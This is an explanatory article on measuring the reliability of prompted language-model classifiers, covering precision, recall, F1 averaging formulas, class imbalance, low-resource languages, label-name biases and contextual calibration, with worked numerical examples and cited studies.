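# Reliability of LLM classifiers across imbalanced labels and languages

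## What a prompted classifier does and how its errors are counted

Text classification sorts texts into categories from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, news topics, or the kinds of attack in police reports. It used to require a program trained on many texts that people had sorted by hand. A large language model, having learned from an enormous amount of writing, can attempt the same job from written instructions. A *prompted classifier* is a language model that receives a prompt with the available categories, or *labels*, and a request to assign them to a text, without any training on the task. A *fine-tuned classifier* is a model that has been trained further on labelled examples of the task, which adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output).

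Online platforms use prompted classifiers to find posts that break their rules, and AI developers use them to filter chatbot prompts and responses for safety. Political scientists use them to code news reports and speeches, and medical researchers use them to sort clinical notes. Part of their appeal is the low price. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) put the cost of classifying 2,000 incident reports with a commercial model at $0.20 to $1.00. But a classifier may do well on one label and badly on another, or well in English and badly in Amharic, and a single overall score can hide these differences.

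### One text, from prompt to label

In Meher's test, the model sorts incidents from the Global Terrorism Database, a University of Maryland record of attacks since 1970, into nine types such as "Assassination", "Hijacking" and "Bombing/Explosion". In the prompt, Meher tells the model that it is an expert classifier, lists the nine names, and asks for a probability for each type that applies. The probabilities must sum to 1 and be in a fixed machine-readable format. The model must copy the names exactly and explain nothing, and it should answer "Unknown" if the description is vague. The prompt contains almost no definitions, so the model has to guess from the names how an assassination differs from an armed assault. The prompt ends with five worked examples, followed by the incident. Meher's main text describes the test as free of examples, but the prompt in the appendix includes them.

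In one of those examples, militants storm a hotel in Nairobi, take hostages and set off explosives in the lobby. The model answer gives 0.3 to bombing, 0.3 to armed assault and 0.4 to hostage-taking in a barricade.

Ordinary software then has to turn these numbers into labels. If it keeps only the highest number, the Nairobi attack is labelled a hostage-taking and nothing else. If it keeps everything above 0.25, the attack gets all three labels. At 0.5, the cut-off Meher used for a fine-tuned classifier, the attack gets none, because the three labels share a total of 1. Meher states no rule for the prompted models. The choice of rule is easy to overlook, but it can change the error rates even when the model stays the same.

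Sometimes a model's answer matches no label on the list because the model invents a category, refuses, or writes a paragraph where the software expected a label. Ajayi, Kachweka and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Detection of Mental Health Conditions and Cyberbullying*, asked the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B to sort social media posts into ten categories, as a comparison for classifiers meant to help human moderators screen posts. About 31.6% of its answers matched no valid label. The problem varies with the model and the prompt, and was unusually visible here. The researchers left the invalid answers out of the model's score, which is a generous way to count. If 90% of the valid answers were right, the model would have labelled only about 62% of all the posts correctly. Researchers can instead ask again, fall back on a default label, or count every invalid answer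 as an error, and each method gives a different score.

The ten-category task is *single-label*, meaning that every post gets exactly one category. Meher's task is *multi-label* because one incident can be both a bombing and an armed assault, so the classifier in effect makes nine yes-or-no decisions. A single-label scheme can count a defensible answer as an error. Ajayi and colleagues show a post that talks of suicide but is labelled bipolar disorder in their data. A fine-tuned classifier answered "suicidal", which counts as wrong. In the multi-label task, Meher counts an incident as correct only if all nine decisions are right, so a classifier that made each decision correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would score about 76%.

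### Counting the errors for one label

Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 posts and has to say which are insults. People have already read the same posts, and their judgements are the *reference labels*. A *confusion matrix* sets the classifier's decisions against the reference labels (all the numbers here are invented):

| | Reference: insult | Reference: not an insult |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier: insult** | 80 | 40 |
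| **Classifier: not an insult** | 20 | 860 |

The 40 posts at the top right are false positives. The 20 at the bottom left are false negatives, or misses. All the usual measures come from the table's four counts.

| Measure | Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What share of all decisions is right? | (80 + 860) / 1,000 | 0.94 |
| Precision | Of the posts given the label, what share truly carry it? | 80 / (80 + 40) | 0.67 |
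| Recall | Of the posts that truly carry the label, what share does the classifier find? | 80 / (80 + 20) | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | Of the posts that do not carry the label, what share wrongly get it? | 40 / (40 + 860) | 0.04 |
| F1 | What is the harmonic mean of precision and recall? | 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) | 0.73 |

The false positive rate and precision both concern false alarms, and people often confuse them. Here only 4% of innocent posts get the label, but a third of the posts that get it are innocent, because there are so many innocent posts. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by labelling everything an insult. If a classifier never uses a label, as can happen when the label is rare, its precision for that label is zero divided by zero and has to be set by convention. *Macro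 F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) sets it to 0.

All of this assumes a fixed cut-off. If the model gives a probability, increasing the cut-off usually raises precision and lowers recall. *Average precision* is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off moves, and it summarises how well the classifier ranks texts for one label. The area under the ROC curve also summarises ranking, but it plots recall against the false positive rate. A classifier that returns only a label name gives just one point on each plot.

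### Averaging over several labels

Now let the classifier choose among three labels for the same 1,000 posts: threat, insult and neither.

| Label | Posts that truly carry it | Posts given it | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 880 | 868 | 841 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Insult | 100 | 120 | 80 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Threat | 20 | 12 | 5 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

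A *micro average* pools all the decisions before scoring. The classifier is right about 926 posts, so micro F1 is 0.93. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, shows that when each text gets exactly one label, micro F1, micro precision, micro recall and accuracy are equal, because each wrong answer counts once as a false positive for the label given and once as a miss for the correct label. A *macro average* scores each label separately and weights the scores equally, which gives (0.96 + 0.73 + 0.31) / 3 = 0.67. The 20 threats therefore affect that figure as much as the 880 harmless posts do. Some papers also report a *weighted* F1, which weights each label's score by the label's size. It behaves much like accuracy despite being an average over labels, and Opitz found no clear reason to prefer it.

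Two formulas are called macro F1. The first averages the F1 scores of the labels, as above. The second averages precision and recall separately over the labels, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020), an overview, uses the second formula. In the three-label example, the first gives 0.667 and the second gives 0.676, a small difference. But Opitz and Burst prove that the second formula never gives the lower score and can exceed the first by as much as 0.5.

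Opitz and Burst's most extreme example has two labels, A and B. The classifier gives A to 10,100 texts, 100 of them correctly, and B to 100 texts, all correctly. The 10,000 texts it wrongly labels A should have been B. A therefore has recall 1 and precision near 0.01, while B has precision 1 and recall near 0.01. Each label has an F1 of about 0.02, and so does the first version of macro F1. The second version averages precision and recall across the labels before combining them, which gives 0.505 for a classifier that labels only about 2% of the texts correctly. The two formulas can also rank two classifiers in opposite orders, and one team learned too late that its contest's organisers were using the other formula. Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the labels' F1 scores, or at least stating the formula. Opitz found a formula for the chosen measure in only 23.8% of 42 papers describing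 recent classification contests.

### Reference labels and prevalence

Every one of these scores measures agreement with the reference labels, and people make those labels, with all the disagreement that implies. The usual check is to have two people label the same texts independently. Raw agreement flatters them when one answer dominates, so researchers often report Cohen's *kappa*:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

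Kappa measures agreement between two labelers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If the labels in the insult table came from two people instead of a classifier and a reference, they would agree on 94% of posts. One marks 12% of posts as insults and the other 10%, so by chance alone both would mark 1.2% and neither would mark 79.2%, for a chance agreement of 80.4%. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.69.

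Ajayi and colleagues did this check on 300 posts, spread evenly over their ten categories. Two authors, who could not see the original labels, agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76. One agreed with the original labels at 0.94 and the other at 0.71. The researchers take this as support for the labels, which seems fair for the set as a whole. The support is weaker for any one category, because each has only about 30 posts and a single kappa over all ten could hide repeated disagreement on one of them.

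*Prevalence* is the share of texts in a given population that truly carry a label. In the invented posts, it is 10% for insults and 2% for threats. Data have *class imbalance* when some labels are far more common than others. In Meher's test data, for example, bombings make up 35.9% of the recorded attack types and hijackings 0.4%. Precision, accuracy and F1 all depend on the population tested, because they shift with prevalence even if the classifier treats each kind of text exactly as before. In the imbalanced test set used by Ajayi and colleagues, 2,557 of the 6,000 posts carry the label "suicide", largely because the researchers drew on a collection from Reddit forums about suicide and depression. That share is far higher than in any ordinary feed, although the researchers describe the test set as reflecting real-world data.

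### What makes a language low-resource

A *low-resource language* is one with little text or labelled data available for training models. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers that use the term and found no agreed definition. Some authors meant a shortage of data, others a shortage of speakers, experts or software, or a language's exclusion from schools and government. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, searched the titles and abstracts of about 80,000 papers and found the term, or a similar one, applied to 1,073 languages, which had from a few hundred to over a billion speakers.

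The best-known scale of language resources comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). It groups about 2,500 languages by how many labelled datasets they have in two large catalogues and how many Wikipedia pages they have, as a proxy for unlabelled text.

| Class | Share of languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.17% | 1.0 billion | Warlpiri, Dahalo |
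| 1 | 8.93% | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Greenlandic, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | 0.76% | 300 million | Zulu, Konkani, Irish |
| 3 | 1.13% | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Hebrew |
| 4 | 0.72% | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean, Dutch |
| 5 | 0.28% | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish, Japanese |

Researchers then choose their own cutoffs on this scale. *MLAIRE* (2026), a protocol for evaluating multilingual search, treats classes 0 to 2 as low-resource, class 3 as medium and classes 4 and 5 as high. For languages without a class, it instead checks whether fewer than a million sentence pairs of translated text are publicly available.

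Languages in the same class can have little in common. Nigatu and colleagues compare Cherokee and Greenlandic. Cherokee is endangered, with around 2,000 speakers, but has better digital support than Greenlandic, which has about 50,000 speakers and is the official language of Greenland. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) also disputes the yardstick, arguing that the size of a language's Wikipedia is often a poor guide to how much text exists, and suggests counting pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Swahili is in class 2 on Joshi and colleagues' scale, but *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) lists it with Chinese and Spanish among the high-resource languages that appear in the most test datasets.

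Massoud and Ahmadi replace the classes with a score from 0 to 100 for 8,168 languages, built from six kinds of resource: text collections, models, benchmarks, parallel translations, grammars and dictionaries. Of these languages, 73.6% score below 10, and those in Class 0 range from 0 to 60. Even this finer score predicts a model's performance only weakly. In one check, on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to classification, they compared performance with resources across 833 languages. The rank correlation was 0.20 for a combined resource score with weights fitted to the task, and 0.36 for the best single kind of resource.

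A language's resource level cannot replace a test in that language, and each *cell*, meaning one label in one language, such as "threat" in Swahili, needs its own test. Published tests seldom provide this detail. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 51 multilingual benchmarks covering 219 languages and found that low-resource languages are typically tested on one to three kinds of task, compared with a median of 14 for the best-resourced. Tests of safety or toxicity, the ones closest to content moderation, covered about 25 dataset-language pairs, almost all of them in better-resourced languages.

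## Why a high average can hide a failing label

Accuracy counts every text once, so a label that few texts carry can affect only a few of the decisions behind the score. Take N texts and let the prevalence of one label be π. The classifier gets recall × πN of the texts that carry the label right. Among the other (1 − π)N texts, it wrongly labels a share equal to the false positive rate and gets the rest right. Adding the two groups of correct decisions and dividing by N gives

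accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false positive rate)

Accuracy is therefore a mean of recall and specificity, weighted by prevalence (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026, *Performance metrics in machine learning*). At a prevalence of 1%, recall has a weight of 0.01, so if it falls from 90% to 30%, accuracy drops by 0.6 of a percentage point. An increase in the false positive rate from 1% to 2% lowers accuracy more, by 0.99 of a point.

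By the same formula, a classifier that never assigns the label has accuracy 1 − π. A classifier that does assign it gains one correct decision for every true case it finds and loses one for every false alarm. Its accuracy is therefore higher only if it finds more true cases than it raises false alarms, which means its precision must exceed 50%. Baygin and colleagues give an example with 100 positive cases among 10,000. A screening model that finds 80 of them and raises 495 false alarms has an accuracy of 94.9%, while a rule that always answers "no" has 99.0%.

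Hate speech researchers encountered this problem years before prompted classifiers. In *Hate Speech Detection*, Zhang and Luo (2018) collected seven Twitter datasets in which 5.8% to 31.6% of tweets were hateful, and found that most earlier work reported only micro averages. In two studies that had published scores for each label, the best F1 for sexist tweets was 47 and 11 points below the overall micro F1. The same ambiguity appears in the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes platforms publish indicators of the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) argue that this should mean precision and recall.

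### Precision falls as a label gets rarer

Precision needs a separate calculation. Of N texts, the classifier correctly gives the label to recall × πN and wrongly gives it to false positive rate × (1 − π)N. Dividing the correct ones by the total gives Bayes' rule for a classifier:

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

The table applies this to 10,000 texts and a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%.

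| Prevalence | True cases | Found | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 92.5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% | 94.5% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% | 95.0% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% | 95.0% |

Only the mix of texts changes from row to row, and precision goes from excellent to nearly nothing while accuracy creeps up.

As a rule of thumb, the false positive rate has to be well below the label's prevalence for most of the labelled texts to deserve the label. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) shows that with one positive for every 100 negatives, if a classifier finds every positive and wrongly labels 1% of the negatives, half the texts it labels are false positives. At a prevalence of 0.1% and a recall of 90%, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.09% for even half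 the labelled texts to be correct.

A classifier with low precision can still be useful. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) gives the example of a medical test with a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 5%, for a condition that one person in a thousand has. Only about 2% of the people who test positive are ill, but a positive result multiplies the probability of illness by 19, and a negative result lowers it to about 1 in 100,000. A classifier like this could reasonably pick out posts for a human moderator to read, but it would be unsuitable for deleting posts automatically, because most of the posts it flagged would be false positives.

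Rare cases are expensive to collect, so researchers build test sets with far more of them than real data contain. As a result, precision measured on a test set is often too high. In *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) argue that it is better to estimate recall and the false positive rate on whatever mix of classes lets both be measured well, and then calculate precision from those rates and the real prevalence, than to rebuild the test set with the real proportions, which would leave very few positives for measuring recall. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, checked this kind of calculation on artificial data. He used a classifier's results on a balanced test set to predict its precision-recall curve for a set with one positive per ten negatives, and the prediction closely matched the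 curve he then measured.

The calculation assumes that the positives are the same kind of text in both populations, and so are the negatives. This holds for Williams's artificial data but is not guaranteed for real data. Suppose a classifier mistakes 10% of insults for threats but only 0.5% of other non-threatening messages. If insults make up 5% of the messages that are not threats, the false positive rate for "threat" is about 1%. If they make up 20%, it is 2.4%. A forum with more insults can therefore have a higher false positive rate even if the classifier handles each insult as before.

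### Two languages and one rare label

Now suppose that a classifier reads 10,000 messages, 9,000 in language A and 1,000 in language B. In each language 1% of the messages are threats, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The only difference is recall, which is 90% in A and 30% in B. (The false alarms below are rounded from 89.1 and 9.9.)

| | Language A | Language B | Pooled | A classifier that never says "threat" |
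|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Threats | 90 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Threats found | 81 | 3 | 84 | 0 |
| Threats missed | 9 | 7 | 16 | 100 |
| False alarms | 89 | 10 | 99 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 98.91% | 98.31% | 98.85% | 99.00% |
| Recall | 90% | 30% | 84% | 0% |
| Precision | 48% | 23% | 46% | undefined |

The classifier misses 10% of threats in language A and 70% in language B. Because only 1% of the examples are threats, this 60-point gap in recall lowers accuracy by only 0.6 points, from 98.9% in A to 98.3% in B. Anyone comparing those two accuracy figures would probably conclude that the classifier works about equally well in both languages.

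Reporting recall instead of accuracy helps only if recall is reported separately for each language. Pooled recall weights each language by its number of threats, so A gets 90% of the weight and the result is a respectable 84%. If the classifier stopped finding the only three threats it catches in B, pooled recall would still be 81% and accuracy would fall by 0.03 percentage points. If it also found three more threats in A, pooled recall would not change.

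### What the other averages repair

Critics of accuracy usually recommend replacing it with macro F1, balanced accuracy, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) or average precision. The first three can be calculated from only the counts above. Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and (1 − false positive rate) or, with several labels, the mean of their recalls. MCC is the correlation between the classifier's yes-or-no decisions and the reference labels. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 on average for guessing.

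| | Language A | Language B | Pooled | Pooled, if recall in B were zero | Never says "threat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for "threat" | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Macro F1 over "threat" and "not a threat" | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| MCC | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0 by convention |

All of these metrics detect the silent classifier, which is an improvement on accuracy. They also separate A from B when computed for each language. But the pooled figures don't reveal the problem in B, because even a total failure there changes them by at most 0.02. Choosing a different formula can't fix this, because the data are pooled before the formula is applied.

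Macro F1 stops common labels from dominating, but it is still an average. If one of twenty labels falls from an F1 of 0.8 to zero, macro F1 drops by only 0.04. With two labels, a high score on the easy one raises the average despite a low score on the hard one. In language B, the macro F1 of 0.63 is the average of 0.26 for threats and 0.99 for everything else.

In *How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?*, Ha, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested models that choose from a list of labels without training on the task. On a dataset of toxic comments, GLiNER had an accuracy of 87.3% but a macro F1 of 50.9%. With two labels, those figures imply an F1 of about 93% on one and 9% on the other. Macro F1 revealed a problem that accuracy had hidden, but it hid another problem on a dataset of emotions. JEV and Quyet had similar macro F1 scores on that dataset, 50.0% and 51.8%, but JEV labelled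 80 of the 132 expressions of disgust as anger. Its F1 for disgust was 21.9%, against 49.1% for Quyet. On anger, JEV had a recall of 85.0%, against 32.5% for Quyet, so someone who needs to find angry messages should clearly prefer JEV, even though the averages slightly favour Quyet.

**Balanced accuracy** does not change with prevalence as long as the rates stay fixed. Opitz compared the common measures and found that only balanced accuracy, also called macro recall, and its close relatives have this property. Balanced accuracy equals the accuracy the classifier would have if every label were equally common. But it leaves out precision, so the classifier in the precision table has a balanced accuracy of 0.925 in every row, whether its precision is 95% or 2%.

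Balanced accuracy also weights errors by the label's prevalence, regardless of the harm each error does. One missed case lowers the score as much as (1 − π)/π false alarms, where π is the prevalence, so at a prevalence of 1% it counts as much as 99 false alarms. That ratio may be about right for threats of violence and absurd for mild rudeness. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, make a similar objection to choosing a cut-off by maximising recall minus the false positive rate, because it treats the two rates as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine.

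When there are several labels, macro recall can hide a weak one, as macro F1 can. Opitz re-examined a 2017 contest to sort tweets into positive, negative and neutral, which ranked systems by macro recall. One of the two joint winners had recalls of 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2% on the three labels, while the fifth-place system had 69.8%, 64.0% and 66.8%. The winner's average was 1.2 points higher, although it missed almost half the tweets in one category. A geometric mean of the recalls, which penalises low values more, puts the fifth-place system slightly ahead.

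*The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) recommends MCC over accuracy and F1 in all scientific fields. Chicco and colleagues later showed that a high MCC guarantees four things: the classifier finds most positives, recognises most negatives, is mostly right when it gives the label, and is mostly right when it withholds it. High balanced accuracy guarantees only three of these, and high F1 only two. This is a strong argument for MCC when there is one label and one population.

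Chicco and Jurman also described MCC as unaffected by imbalance, and the later paper's own algebra contradicts that:

MCC = (recall − false positive rate) × √[π(1 − π) / (β(1 − β))]

Here β is the share of all texts that get the label. When the label is rare and the classifier gives it too often, the square root is well below 1. Chicco and colleagues compare a classifier that correctly classifies 70% of positives and 70% of negatives with one that correctly classifies 80% of each. The first has an MCC of 0.4 on a balanced dataset, and the second has an MCC of 0.3 on a dataset with 5% positives. Because the better classifier gets the lower score, Chicco and colleagues advise against comparing MCC across datasets with different prevalence.

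**Average precision** does not depend on a single cut-off, but it depends on prevalence. According to *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for image analysis, a random classifier has an average precision equal to the prevalence. A score of 0.30 is therefore poor for a label that half the texts carry but impressive for one that 1% carry. Baygin and colleagues lowered the prevalence from 50% to 1% while keeping the score distributions of positives and negatives fixed. Average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. The area under the ROC curve stayed at 0.866 because it measures how often a random positive outranks a random negative, which does not depend on the number of negatives.

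Pooling languages creates a further problem for average precision. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that the area under the precision-recall curve gives more credit for correcting a mistake near the top of the ranking than one further down. When a label is much more common in one group, texts from that group tend to fill the top. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, repeatedly picking the best of 15 random adjustments to the ranking. Picking by the precision-recall area improved the ranking in the 5% group but worsened it in the 1% group, while picking by the ROC area improved it in both.

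The paper's tests on four real datasets, with groups defined by sex and race, found the same bias where prevalence differed widely between groups and mixed results elsewhere. The tests did not cover languages, but a team that tunes a classifier on pooled data, with many threats in one language and few in another, is in the same position and should probably expect the gains to go to the language with more threats.

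### Comparing F1 scores between populations

Reports on multilingual classifiers often list one F1 score per language. Ranking languages by these scores is meaningful only if the label is about equally common in each language's test set. The classifier in the precision table has an F1 of 0.92 at a prevalence of 50%, 0.77 at 10%, 0.26 at 1% and 0.03 at 0.1%, even though its error rates on positive and negative examples stay the same.

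F1 can be higher in the language where the classifier performs worse. Suppose the threat example included a language C, with a prevalence of 10%, a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 3%. Both rates are worse than in language A, where recall is 90% and the false positive rate is 1%. Yet F1 is 0.71 in C and 0.62 in A, because threats are ten times as common in C. If the prevalence in C were also 1%, F1 there would be 0.30.

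Prevalence can also change which of two classifiers scores higher in the same language, as Brabec and colleagues show for both F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two classifiers from Meta, called "judges", that check chatbot responses for safety violations. Of the 1,000 test responses, 83 are violations. The sensitive judge finds 63 violations and raises 133 false alarms, while the cautious judge finds 47 and raises 69. The cautious judge has the higher F1, 0.47 against 0.45. If half the responses were violations and both judges kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, the sensitive judge would have the higher F1, 0.80 against 0.69.

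To compare languages fairly, one can report recall and the false positive rate for each language instead of F1, or recompute every language's F1 at the same prevalence, which Opitz calls prevalence calibration. The second method gives a single number per language, but someone has to choose the prevalence, and as the two judges show, that choice can determine which scores higher. Brabec and colleagues suggest plotting F1 over a range of prevalences instead. With more than two labels, the recalculation needs the full confusion matrix, because the false positives for one label depend on how common each of the others is.

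### When an average is the right number

A single average lets someone choosing among thirty models rank them. A pooled score is also computed from more texts than the score for any one label or language, so it varies less from sample to sample. McDermott and colleagues distinguish between comparing models in general, when nobody yet knows where a model will be used or how much harm its mistakes will do, and judging a model for a particular use. A single score is much better suited to the general comparison.

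Sometimes one average even follows from the purpose. Collot and colleagues want judges that can tell which of several chatbots breaks the rules more often. If a chatbot's true violation rate is x, a judge will report a rate of

recall × x + false positive rate × (1 − x)

The measured difference between two chatbots' violation rates is therefore the true difference multiplied by (recall − false positive rate). Balanced accuracy rises and falls with that factor, so it is a natural measure for choosing a judge. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, the one with the highest balanced accuracy was the best at ranking chatbots 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the one with the highest accuracy and 61.7% for the one with the highest F1. The simulation drew each judge's recall and false positive rate at random between 0 and 1, which includes many judges nobody would use, so the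 size of the advantage may be different in practice. The algebra doesn't depend on the simulation, but it applies only to comparing rates and assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every chatbot. For deciding what to do about each response, the sensitive judge is the better choice only if a missed violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, because it finds 16 more violations than the cautious judge but raises 64 more false alarms.

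Accuracy has its own proper use. The expected cost of a classifier's errors per text is

cost of a miss × π × (1 − recall) + cost of a false alarm × (1 − π) × false positive rate

If both kinds of error are equally harmful and the test set has the same mix of texts as the real population, the total harm from errors is proportional to 1 − accuracy, so the most accurate classifier does the least harm. Sorting news articles by topic for an archive may well come close to meeting these conditions. If missing a threat were no worse than flagging an innocent message, the best choice in the two-language example would be the classifier that never predicts "threat", because it makes 100 errors instead of 115. Anyone who finds that unacceptable already believes that one error is worse than the other, and should include that difference in the calculation.

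The cut-off with the highest F1 may not be the best one when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Baygin and colleagues compared five rules for choosing a cut-off on data with a prevalence of 10%, counting each miss as 20 false alarms. The cut-off that maximised F1 on the validation data also had the highest F1 on the test data, 0.738, but it had the highest weighted error total of the five, equivalent to 473.5 false alarms per 1,000 cases. A rule that required a recall of at least 95% had an F1 of only 0.515 but the lowest total, 274.0.

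Whether a classifier is worth using can also differ between languages, depending on how much worse a missed threat is than a false alarm. In the threat example, using the classifier on the pooled messages is better than flagging nothing if a missed threat is at least 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. This threshold is 1.1 in language A but 3.3 in language B, because the classifier raises about ten false alarms in language B for the three threats it finds there.

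## Experiments that change the labels, the prompt or the examples

Some of a prompted classifier's errors come mainly from the prompt rather than the texts it classifies. When researchers keep the texts fixed and change only the label names, the examples in the prompt or the order of those examples, the classifier chooses some labels more often and others less often.

### Labels a model favours whatever the text

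Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave a small version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and asked it to label others as positive or negative. Reordering the four examples could change accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. One cause was *majority-label bias*, in which the model too often chose the label most common among the examples. Another was *recency bias*, in which it favoured labels near the end of the prompt. Recency bias could outweigh majority-label bias. After three positive examples and a final negative one, the model answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time.

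A model can also favour a label without seeing any examples, because the label's name was common in its training text. Zhao and colleagues called this *common-token bias* (a token is a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes as one unit). On a set of encyclopedia entries spread evenly over 14 categories, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The correlation between a category name's frequency on the web and how often GPT-3 chose it was 0.67. Translating the label names would change their frequencies.

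In 2023, Fei and colleagues described *domain-label bias*, in which the typical vocabulary of a task's texts makes the model favour a label, according to *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025). On a forum about horror films, ordinary talk of knives and blood might lead a classifier to choose "threat".

These preferences can leave one label with very low recall. In *COBias and Debias* (Lin and You, 2024), Llama-2-13B sorted 5,000 news articles into four topics of roughly equal size. It correctly labeled 97% of the business stories but only 19% of the technology stories, because it labeled 822 of the 1,240 technology stories as business. Overall accuracy was still 75%. The paper measures such gaps with *COBias*, the average difference in recall over all pairs of labels, which was about 42 points here.

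A model does not always favour the most common label. *Ensemble Debiasing Across Class and Sample Levels for Fairer Prompting Accuracy* (Lin, Wang and You, 2025) tested the same model on sentences about pairs of drugs, with five labels for the kind of interaction. Judging by the scores, about four-fifths of the pairs are "negative" (no interaction), but the model found almost none of them. With one worked example in the prompt, it found every "mechanism" case and no "effect" cases; switching to a different example changed this to 0.3% of the "mechanism" cases and 91% of the "effect" cases. Its accuracy averaged 7.2%, and the much larger Llama-2-70B reached only 8.8%.

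Newer models show the problem too, though often less severely. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on question sets in which each answer was correct equally often. The models leaned towards "no" on yes-or-no questions. When the labels were the digits 0, 1 and 2, they leaned strongly towards 1, and Llama 3.1 8B never answered 2. Larger models and versions trained to follow instructions usually spread their answers more evenly.

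In *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly? (2026)*, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorted comments from peer reviews into positive bias, negative bias and no bias. It tended to choose "no bias" when a comment mixed remarks about language with legitimate criticism of methods. This may reflect a preference for that label, but such comments are also hard to classify, and only a test that varies the labels or examples could separate the two explanations.

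### Long and short label names

When software scores each possible label, it usually multiplies the probabilities of the label's tokens. Suppose "Health" is one token with a probability of 0.30, and "Business & Finance" is three tokens with probabilities of 0.40, 0.80 and 0.80. The longer label scores 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.26, below the 0.30 for "Health", although each of its tokens is more probable than "Health". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call this *label length bias*.

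Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, an obvious remedy, favours label names with predictable endings. If the first token of a three-token name has a probability of only 0.10 and the other two are certain to follow, the geometric mean is 0.46, higher than the 0.30 for "Health". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense added the opening lines of *A Tale of Two Cities* to a list of sentiment labels, and the geometric mean gave those lines the highest score for an enthusiastic product review.

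Their correction takes the geometric mean and divides it by the value the same label gets on an empty or meaningless input. In tests without examples on Llama 3.1 8B, the correction raised average macro F1 over eight datasets from 30.6 with raw probabilities to 46.7. Each step alone scored lower than raw probabilities, with 24.9 for the geometric mean and 5.7 for the division. The problem persisted in the 70B version of the model, where the correction raised the score from 32.0 to 47.6.

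Most users of prompted classifiers would probably see smaller gains, because the prompts in this experiment did not list the labels. On two datasets with only four or five labels, five examples were enough to show the model every label, and the correction lowered the 8B model's macro F1 from 83.8 to 78.0 on one and from 42.3 to 38.2 on the other. The penalty on long names should also have less effect on a classifier that writes out its answer than on one that uses software to score every complete label.

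### Calibration, step by step

Zhao and colleagues proposed *contextual calibration*, a correction that needs no labelled data. It measures the probability the model gives each label when the input has no content, then divides the model's probabilities for real inputs by those values. In their example, the prompt contained two labelled film reviews, and the model gave "positive" a probability of 61.8% when the text to classify was just "N/A". The table applies the method to an invented review that the model rates as slightly positive.

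| Step | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure the probabilities on "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| 2. Measure the probabilities on the review | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 3. Divide step 2 by step 1 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 4. Renormalise so that they sum to 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

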